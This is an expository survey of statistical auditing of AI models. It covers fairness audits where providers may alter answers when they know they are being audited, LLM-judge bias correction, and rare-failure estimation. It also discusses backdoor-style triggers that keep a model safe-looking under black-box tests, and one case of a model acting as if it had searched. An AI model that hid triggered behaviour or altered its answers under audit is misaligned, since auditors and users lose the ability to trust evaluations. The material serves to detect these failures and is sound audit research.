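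As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the change a provider could make undetected fell to zero for smiling but stayed above zero for another photo attribute and for both types of employment model. Smiling is easier to predict, so an honest model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. A larger audit measures the error rate more precisely but doesn't lower it on harder tasks. Loans are particularly difficult because refused applicants have no repayment labels.

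### Hiding which answers count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the auditor conceal which queries it uses. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. The provider can't alter its answers after committing to them, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. For a 128-megabyte database, each lookup takes about 0.03 seconds.

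The subset also includes a few check queries, for which the auditor already knows the model's usual answer. The chance that at least one of them exposes an altered answer is

1 − (1 − q × f)ᵏ

where k is the number of check queries, f is the share of answers that the provider altered, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query as such. The table shows the results for 50 check queries, with q at 0.8.

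| Dataset and groups | Provider knows the audit set | Audit set hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is hardest when the gap is small or one group is rare, because the provider then needs to alter only a few answers to change the result. On the credit card data, the auditor would need about 330 check queries for a 95% chance of detection, even with the audit set hidden.

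The benefit of hiding the audit set may also be smaller than in the table. The calculations are based on the assumption that a provider who knows the audit set conceals half of its gap, while one who doesn't removes the whole gap to be safe. This difference roughly doubles the share of altered answers and accounts for the entire benefit. An auditor can't count on providers removing the whole gap, since some might accept a higher risk of failing the audit.

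Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest obtaining the known answers for the check queries from crowdsourcing or the provider's public interface. Crowdsourcing works only if people report what the model told them. If they give their own opinion of the right answer, the auditor can't tell whether a mismatch is manipulation or an ordinary model error. The candidate cases must represent the model's real users, because the provider knows the whole set and could behave differently outside it.

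An auditor with no outside information can tolerate some false answers if they are irregular enough. In their work on bias probes, Ajarra and Basu allow a provider to falsify any reply with a probability below one half, and to adapt to the auditor's current estimate. The number of queries needed then grows much as it does with an honest provider, with additional terms that depend on how often the replies are false. The guarantee does not cover a provider that always falsifies its answers about one type of applicant.

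*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* and the hidden audit set both assume that the provider may cheat and the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a provider that colludes with one of several collaborating auditors. Cryptographic proofs can show that an auditor calculated a result correctly, but not that the numbers it used were the model's real answers.

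## Judging answers with few ground-truth labels

The previous sections were mostly about saving queries, but for the chat model, getting ground-truth labels takes the most effort. Suppose a doctor reads 200 randomly chosen answers to difficult health questions and accepts 80% of them. The margin of error on that figure is 5.5 points. Labelling another 200 would reduce it to 3.9 points but take the doctor ten more hours, at three minutes per answer.

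Comparing groups leaves fewer labels for each one. If only 40 of the 200 questions come from older patients, the margin of error for that group is 12.4 points. Some measures use even fewer labels. The true positive rate is the share of people deserving a favourable decision who receive one, so it uses only those people's labels. In an example from *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020), the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group deserve a favourable decision, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Measuring that 5-point difference to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, takes at least 96,000 labels, because only 4% of them concern deserving people in the smaller group.

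### Correcting a cheap grader

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person. Its grades are cheap but biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges are to 12 biases, such as a preference for longer answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall and Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 10.2, where lower is better. The prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the graded examples in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed answers being accepted, the measured accuracy on one set of video questions rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same.

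Prediction-powered estimation uses a few ground-truth labels to measure this bias and remove it:

1. The auditor collects many answers from the model, and the judge grades all of them.
2. The doctor grades a random sample of n answers, which leaves N answers with only the judge's grade.
3. On the n labelled answers, the auditor subtracts the judge's acceptance rate from the doctor's.
4. The auditor adds this difference to the judge's acceptance rate on the other N answers.

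The result is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge's bias affects both acceptance rates equally on average and cancels out. This requires the labelled answers to be a random sample and the judge to grade both sets in the same way, with the same prompt. The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's grade) / N + Var(doctor's grade − judge's grade) / n

More grades from the judge shrink the first term but not the second. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the second term using the judge's error rates. For accept-or-reject grades, the second term is the share of answers on which the doctor and the judge disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias, all divided by n.

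Suppose the 200 labelled answers come out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Doctor rejects | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge accepts 82% of these answers and the doctor accepts 80%, so the judge's rate is 2 points too high. If the judge accepts 84% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 82%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.

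The auditor can reduce the margin further by giving the judge's grades a weight w:

estimate = 80% + w × (84% − 82%)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the best weight as the covariance of the two graders' verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here the best weight is 0.69, which gives an estimate of 81.4% with a margin of 4.1 points. Without the judge, the doctor would have to label about 363 answers to get the same margin, so the judge saves about eight hours of reading.

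When cheap grades are abundant, the best weight reduces the variance from Var(doctor's grade)/n to

(1 − r²) × Var(doctor's grade) / n

where r is the correlation between the doctor's grades and the judge's. Each label is then worth 1/(1 − r²) ordinary ones. In the example r is 0.68, so the gain is 1.85 with unlimited cheap grades and 1.82 with 10,000.

Each grade from the judge requires an answer from the audited model, so this method needs fewer labels but more queries. An auditor limited to 1,000 queries would have only 800 answers left for the judge to grade alone, and the gain would fall to 1.58.

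The gain is also smaller when failures are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 500 answers, including 150 of the unsafe ones. The judge agrees with the doctor on 96% of answers, but r² is only 0.21 and the gain is 1.27. With a weight of 1, the correction would roughly double the variance compared with ignoring the judge, because the judge and the doctor disagree on 4% of answers and only 2% are unsafe.

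### Choosing which answers to label

The auditor can also use the judge to decide which answers the doctor should read, which is called active testing. It differs from the adaptive queries discussed earlier because the model has already answered, and the auditor is choosing which answers to have labeled.

In the example with 200 unsafe answers, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them. Suppose the doctor instead reads 50 of the 500 flagged answers and 150 of the 9,500 others, and finds on average about 15 unsafe answers in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The raw rate of 7.9% is far above the true 2% because flagged answers make up 25% of the sample but only 5% of the pool. To correct this, the auditor weights each answer by its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the sample. A flagged answer gets a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and any other answer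 gets 0.95/0.75 = 1.27, which brings the average estimate back to 2%.

The standard error is 0.65 points, compared with 0.99 for a random sample, so the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 470 random ones. The same judge gave a gain of only 1.27 when the auditor used it just to correct the estimate. But the result depends heavily on a few answers that the judge missed, because each unsafe answer the doctor finds among the 150 unflagged ones raises the estimate by 0.63 points.

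*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines choosing which cases to label with correcting for a grading model's errors. The grading model first predicts the right label for every case in the pool, which gives each case a provisional loss (a measure of how wrong the audited model is). A second model, the surrogate, estimates how much of the true loss the provisional loss is likely to leave unexplained. The auditor is more likely to pick cases where this remainder seems large, and weights each label to correct for the uneven chances of selection. The resulting loss estimate is unbiased if the weight given to the grading model's predictions is fixed in advance. Learning that weight from the labels introduces a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

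They tested the method on four tabular datasets and on image classification, with 500 labels per audit and 1,000 repeated audits. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated loss for Keggdirected, a dataset about metabolic pathways, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| Method | Keggdirected | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.00041 | 0.0013 |
| Active testing, no cheap grader | 0.000014 | 0.0025 |
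| Combined method, weight 0.5 | 0.000011 | 0.00010 |
| Combined method, weight 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00017 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined method with a weight of 0.5 had one-thirteenth the squared error of random sampling. A random sample would need roughly 4,000 of the pool's 10,000 labels to do as well. Active testing without the cheap grader did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. When a surrogate wrongly treats a case as unimportant, that case is unlikely to be chosen but gets a very large weight if it is. Intervals meant to contain the true loss 90% of the time did so in 68% of audits with active testing alone, compared with about 90% for the combined method.

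An audit of a chat model would probably save fewer labels than these experiments did. The experiments measured losses that can be far larger for some cases than for others, so finding the worst cases is valuable. With accept-or-reject verdicts, every rejected answer counts the same. The image experiments also kept the surrogate fixed throughout, so it must have learned from labelled data that an outside auditor might not have.

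### Filling in missing labels in a fairness audit

If the lender returns a score for each applicant, a regulator can use it to estimate the missing labels. In an early version of this idea, Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to fit a curve for each group that converts the model's score into the probability of a positive outcome, such as repayment. The groups' curves can differ, but a shared prior distribution keeps them from differing too much when labels are scarce. The regulator then applies the curves to the unlabelled cases and calculates the gap between groups from all the cases, labelled and unlabelled.

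With ten labels, Ji and colleagues' method reduced the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between racial groups from 16.5 points to 3.9 for a neural network on the Adult income data. With 200 labels, it reduced the error in the true-positive gap between men and women from 16.3 points to 4.3. But on a small German credit dataset, it raised the error in one true-positive gap from 0.7 to 1.6 points. Ji and colleagues also found that their intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the curve they assumed had the wrong shape.

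Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, simulated a case where the assumption behind the curve was false. Ji and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels but less than 40% with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Their own method, Infairness, replaces the curve with a flexible regression for each group, which can also use information such as age or insurance type. Its inputs must include the model's score and its yes-or-no decision. The fitted probabilities then have the right average among favourable decisions and among unfavourable ones, even if the regression is otherwise wrong. The estimated gap therefore approaches the true gap as labels accumulate, although a poor regression may save few labels.

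Gao and Gronsbell used Infairness to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had expert labels for 872 patients and another 28,766 patients without labels. Infairness reduced the variance of the two estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so about 490 labels would have given the precision that normally takes 872. Labelling one summary can take up to 10 minutes, so this could save more than 60 hours. Neither gap was statistically significant.

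The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, either overall or within each group. Repayment records do not meet this condition because refused applicants have none, and weighting can't correct for the missing records.

### When group membership is missing

A regulator may instead have the lender's decisions but not know which applicants are men. Gao and Gronsbell, like Ji and colleagues, assume that the auditor knows every person's group. The regulator could guess each applicant's sex from something else on the form, but wrong guesses can make the measured gap too large or too small.

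Suppose the regulator guesses gender from occupation and is wrong about 20% of the people in each guessed group. The true approval rates are 62% for men and 51% for women. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the approval rate is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 51% = 59.8% among people guessed to be men and 53.2% among people guessed to be women. The measured gap is therefore 6.6 percentage points instead of 11.

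If the lender's model decides based on occupation alone, the same guesses exaggerate the gap. With equal numbers of men and women, the model would have to approve 65.7% of applicants in the occupations the regulator treats as male and 47.3% in the others to produce the true rates, so the measured gap would be 18.3 points. The regulator therefore can't correct the gap just by knowing that 20% of its guesses are wrong.

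The regulator could solve this by asking a random sample of applicants for their sex and treating the guesses as approximate labels. Men's approval rate is the share of all applicants who are approved men, divided by the share who are men. Both shares are averages, so prediction-powered estimation can correct the guess-based estimate of each. The number of labels this saves again depends on how accurate the guesses are. People who decline to answer may differ from those who reply, which would make the sample less reliable.

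### The factor-of-two limit

Prediction-powered estimation can't replace nearly all the doctor's work with a judge that is no more accurate than the evaluated model. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in this case, no unbiased method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, however many grades the auditor collects from the judge.

The first part of the proof shows that when the labelled cases are a random sample and verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the prediction-powered estimator with the best weight. The gain is therefore at most 1/(1 − r²). The second part shows that r² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model is correct.

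The second part follows from counting mistakes. The model's mistakes are the bad answers, some of which the judge accepts and the rest of which it rejects. The judge's mistakes are the bad answers it accepts and the good answers it rejects. Both totals include the bad answers the judge accepts, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must reject at least as many good answers as bad ones. At most half of its rejections are then correct.

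Suppose the model gives 800 good answers out of 1,000, and the judge agrees with the doctor on 800. At best, the judge accepts 600 answers that are all good and rejects 400, of which half are good. The doctor's verdict on a rejected answer is then as uncertain as a coin toss. Knowing the judge's grades reduces the average variance from 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, a gain of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6. In general, if the model is right with frequency b and the judge agrees with the doctor equally often, the maximum gain is 2b. The gain therefore approaches its limit of two only when the model is almost always right.

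High agreement between the judge and the doctor does not guarantee that the judge's grades will save labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts 95% of its answers at random will agree with the doctor on 90.5% of them. The judge's acceptance rate also matches the model's accuracy, but its grades have zero correlation with the doctor's, so they save no labels.

Using the judge's grades without correction can exactly reverse the ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues consider models that answer yes-or-no questions and are right wherever the judge is right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake, so more accurate models get lower scores.

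The gains in the experiments were mostly well below two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, they checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human experts. The maximum gain stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the gain, but it exceeded two only for models weaker than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem holds whichever models the auditor uses. It also applies to human graders, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they are grading.

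Auditors can exceed the limit by choosing which answers to label. In the active testing example, the judge agreed with the doctor on 96% of answers and the model was safe 98% of the time, so the theorem limits the gain from a random sample. Choosing the answers gave a gain of 2.3. Dividing the pool into strata can also help if the judge is better than the model in some of them, but Dorner and colleagues rarely saw this. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six of 57 MMLU subjects.

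### Stronger judges and known error rates

The maximum gain is higher if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is 2/ε. In the worked example with 200 labels, the judge disagreed with the doctor on 10% of answers and the doctor rejected 20%, so ε was 0.5 and the maximum gain was 4. The actual gain was 1.85.

A judge more accurate than the audited model is easiest to find when the model is small or old, or when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. A doctor's notes on what a safe answer must contain could make checking easier for the judge. If the model is already fairly safe, the judge must be very accurate. For example, if 2% of the chat model's answers are unsafe, the gain can exceed two only if the judge disagrees with the doctor on fewer than 2% of answers.

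Another possibility is that the auditor already knows the judge's error rates, perhaps from earlier tests. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analyse this case. Let t be the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags and f the share of safe answers that it flags. The true unsafe rate is then

(share of all answers flagged − f) / (t − f)

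If t and f are known exactly, the auditor doesn't need the doctor's labels to measure the judge's bias, and more grades from the judge keep improving the estimate. In the example with 200 labels and 10,000 of the judge's grades, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 24 times as many ordinary labels.

Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can undo this advantage. In the rare-failure example, the judge flags 75% of unsafe answers (t) and 3.6% of safe ones (f), or 5% of all answers, and the formula correctly gives an unsafe rate of 2%. An auditor who assumed that the judge flags 4.6% of safe answers would get 0.6%. Collecting more grades from the judge would make the auditor more certain of the wrong figure. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, mistakes in f matter much more than mistakes in t.

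In practice, the method uses the labelled answers to calculate a range for each error rate, then finds the unsafe rate that best fits all the grades while keeping t and f within those ranges. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest improvements when labels were scarcest.

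These gains are modest because the ranges come from the same labels and add no outside information. The method reduces variance by accepting a small bias. Larger gains would require independent knowledge of the judge's error rates for this model and these questions. Rates measured on another model may not apply, because a judge that is good at catching one model's mistakes may miss the kind another makes.

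### Separating bias from quality

Prediction-powered estimation corrects a judge's total bias but doesn't identify its sources. Many evaluators instead try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, without any ground-truth labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators can't measure the size of this kind of bias from ordinary comparisons between answers.

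They study judges that see two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. The usual model gives the log-odds that the judge prefers A, which is shown first, as

quality(A) − quality(B) + c × (style(A) − style(B)) + k

Here style is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaborate answers, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge favours an elaborate answer over a terse one by 1 unit. The elaborate answer could be 1 unit better, or the two could be equally good and c could be 1. Every prediction stays the same if we add any amount to the quality of all elaborate answers and subtract it from c. In tests, 48 sets of comparisons by real judges contained no information about c, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. The auditor can measure k, however, by swapping the order of the answers.

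Programs that claim to estimate c from such data therefore rely on an assumption, usually that style is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues built test answers that met this assumption and tried to pick the best five out of 30. Correcting for style helped five cheap judges, raising the share of the best five they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for most of the stronger judges, which already found all five. On a set of news summaries where human raters scored the longer ones higher, the correction reduced the share found from 52% to 43%.

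A few ground-truth labels can show whether the correction is appropriate. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected model agrees with a set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where it would have done harm, but the sample was small, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and even with 40 trusted comparisons it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where style was irrelevant to quality.

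The auditor can also measure c directly by presenting terse and elaborate versions of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, any preference that remains after allowing for order is a preference for style. Xu and colleagues used such pairs to estimate c without assuming anything about how style and quality are related. In a health audit, a doctor would have to check that the versions are equally good, since an extra sentence explaining when to seek help could make an answer safer.

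## Behaviour too rare for the budget

Random sampling estimates common rates well, but it can miss a rare behaviour completely. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, one random query misses it with probability 1 − p, and m independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose the chat model gives a dangerous answer to one health question in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random questions all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the auditor has a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A 95% chance requires m queries, where (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 and p is the fault rate. When p is small, m is close to 3/p, which is about 30,000 here.

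| How often the behaviour occurs | Events per million uses | Chance that 1,000 queries catch it | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1% | 3 million |

The formula also shows what a clean result rules out. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 random answers and calls none of them unsafe. If the true rate were 0.3%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. (The exact interval described earlier is two-sided, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.37%.) But a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 unsafe answers per million uses. To rule out more than one per million, the auditor would need 3 million answers with no failures, which would take the doctor 150,000 hours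 to read.

An LLM judge could screen the answers first, but when failures are this rare, its false alarms may outnumber them. Among 30,000 answers with three unsafe ones, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would flag about 30 of them. The doctor could check every flagged answer in under two hours but would not see any unsafe answers the judge missed.

Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes more queries than finding one example of it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this distinction for software, where a single failing input proves that failure is possible but not that the failure rate exceeds a required limit. If an auditor sends 30,000 questions and finds three unsafe answers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 21 to 292 unsafe answers per million questions.

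### Triggers that are rare in tests but common in use

These calculations assume that the auditor's questions come from the same population as the patients' questions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an auditor can be when this assumption fails. The unsafe models in this analysis answer exactly as a safe model would unless the input meets a certain condition, called a trigger. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

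The auditor sends random queries from a test pool and estimates the model's average loss in real use, where the loss of an answer runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). However the auditor calculates the estimate, its expected error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one, where

- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger,
- δ is the share of inputs in real use that contain it,
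- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, and
- m is the number of queries.

Suppose the chat model gives unsafe advice whenever a question mixes English and Spanish, and is safe otherwise, so L is 1. Such questions make up 1 in 10,000 of the auditor's pool but 10% of what patients send. With 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.1/4 × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points.

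The bound comes from the 90.5% chance that the sample contains no mixed-language question. In that case, the answers look the same whether the model is safe or not. The true unsafe rate is either 0% or 10%, so the auditor does best to report 5%, which is off by 5 points either way. Multiplying those 5 points by 90.5% gives an expected error of 4.5 points. The formula gives half that because the proof uses a loose inequality.

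Most of this error comes from the mismatch between the two populations. If the auditor could sample patients' real questions, ε would equal δ, and the bound for 1,000 queries could not exceed 0.01 points.

Records of real conversations can help predict how often a model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. From the replies, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use. Outside auditors can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The same automated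 grader produced both the predicted and the actual rates, so these figures exclude the grader's own errors.

Realistic questions don't help if the rest of the test is unrealistic. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, rather than to the choice of conversations. Their method is also limited by sample size, like any random sampling. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

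### Triggers without a pattern

An auditor who can choose any input could try mixed-language questions on purpose. Srivastava therefore proves a separate bound for adaptive queries, using triggers that follow no pattern. Imagine that someone went through every possible input and made each one a trigger with probability ε, independently of the others. Whatever the auditor has learned from earlier answers, the next new input still has a probability of ε of being a trigger, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. The expected error is at least

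(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 queries, the auditor has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger. But the guaranteed error is only 0.002 percentage points, or about 23 events per million uses, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, no more common among patients' questions than anywhere else. The unsafe model therefore does harm in about 100 of every million uses, so an auditor who reported a rate of zero without sending any queries would be off by that much on average.

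An adaptive auditor can be badly wrong only if triggers are far more common in use than among the inputs the auditor can find. Srivastava's proof that this can happen assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, there are triggers that no auditor with realistic computing power can detect through queries, even when every input in real use contains one. The result also requires that the auditor have no access to inputs from real use, since resending one would set off the behaviour.

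Srivastava constructs these models as worst cases and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them. The triggers of real models may have a structure that a search can exploit. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the audited model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. An auditor who sent the original request 1,000 times would almost certainly see no harmful answer. One who sent each rewording ten times, for 250 queries, would have an 88% chance of seeing the worst one produce a harmful answer at least once.

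A search is hard when each answer rules out little, as in the earlier example of a million models that each refuse a different applicant. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a version of this for policies, the rules by which a trained agent chooses its actions. Suppose M policies all earn close to the highest possible reward but differ measurably in what they do, and at most b of them depart from the usual action in any one situation. After n queries, the auditor can name the deployed policy with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. If each of 1,024 policies departs from the usual action in a different situation, b is 1 and 90% success takes 921 queries.

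An audit can be easy even when there are many candidates. On an 8-by-8 grid there are 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify an agent's route in 14 queries by asking for its move at each step. Half the routes leave the starting corner in one direction and half in the other, so the first answer rules out half of them.

Noise makes a hidden departure much harder to find. If there are 64 places to check and the trigger only raises the chance of an action from 50% to 58% in one of them, Shihab and colleagues' bound is on the order of 10,000 samples.

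### Aiming queries at likely failures

An auditor who suspects that certain inputs cause failures can sample them more heavily, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same weights as active testing in the previous section. Each input's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 1% of patients' questions are about combining medicines, and the chat model answers 1% of those unsafely and all others safely. The overall rate of unsafe answers is then 100 per million. If the auditor sends 1,000 random questions, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer is 9.5%. If the auditor instead sends 500 questions about combining medicines and 500 others, the chance is 99.3%. Each unsafe answer about medicines then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so five of them among the 1,000 answers give an estimate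 of 100 per million. The standard error is about 45 per million, compared with 316 per million for the random questions.

However, this audit provides less evidence about failures that the auditor didn't expect. If the 500 other questions produce no unsafe answers, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 5,900 unsafe answers per million uses. With a random sample of 1,000 questions and no unsafe answers, the upper bound would have been 3,000 per million.

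The auditor can also learn during the audit which questions the model is likely to get wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method for models that answer almost every benchmark question correctly (five nines means 99.999%). The auditor sends a batch of questions, shifts the sampling towards questions like those the model got wrong, and repeats. Including some questions from the original distribution limits the weights. If a tenth of the sample comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. The auditor needs to know only which answers were wrong and how likely each question is in the original distribution. But the method needs some failures in the early batches, and it works best when failures cluster, as they did in this benchmark.

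An auditor with access to the weights can start searching before any failure appears. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used gradients, which show how changing each part of the input would raise the model's score for a chosen output. They tested models of one to four layers on randomly generated text, with outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to obtain the true probabilities. With about 65,000 model calls, gradient-guided importance sampling gave better estimates than random sampling, which would almost never have produced the output.

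If the search finds no input that produces the output, importance sampling estimates the output's probability as zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating it. This method doesn't require such an input, and it beat random sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the same problem into easier steps. If a tenth of inputs reach a certain score, a tenth of those reach a higher one, and so on, six steps are enough to measure a probability of one in a million. The auditor needs a score that shows how close each input came to producing the output, which a one-word decision doesn't provide.

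### Rare answers to the same question

A failure can also be rare because the model answers the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

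To estimate the probability for each request with fewer answers, they applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the questions:

1. Add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, which makes it more willing to comply. This produces an unsafe copy.
2. Sample answers from the copy and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

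If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 2% of the time and the original gives it twice in a million, the answer's weight is 0.0001. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers, which would contain only about one harmful answer at that probability, so the comparison is rough.

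The unsafe copy has to fail in the same ways as the original, or the weights become unreliable, as they do in active testing with a poor surrogate. This happened in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested several methods on insecure code. When the samples covered the failures poorly, importance sampling gave estimates far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure dominated the result.

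Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the harmful answers Angell and colleagues need to build the unsafe copy may themselves be too rare to collect. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the copy's weights, using a substitute score that rises as the copy gets closer to the rare event. They limit how far the copy drifts from the original during training so that the importance weights stay stable.

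The method was tested on more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The events were simple, such as whether a particular token appears, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to check a model against a precise limit.

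In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building an unsafe copy. They periodically move the budget to the half-finished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal representations. An auditor who sees only finished answers therefore can't use this method either.

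### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each test question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers the question once, and extrapolates to a much larger number of questions. These probabilities can be above zero even if the auditor has seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

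Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third each time the questions become ten times rarer. One question in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%. An auditor with 1,000 questions could predict that a deployment with a million will include some that elicit the behaviour about one time in 15.

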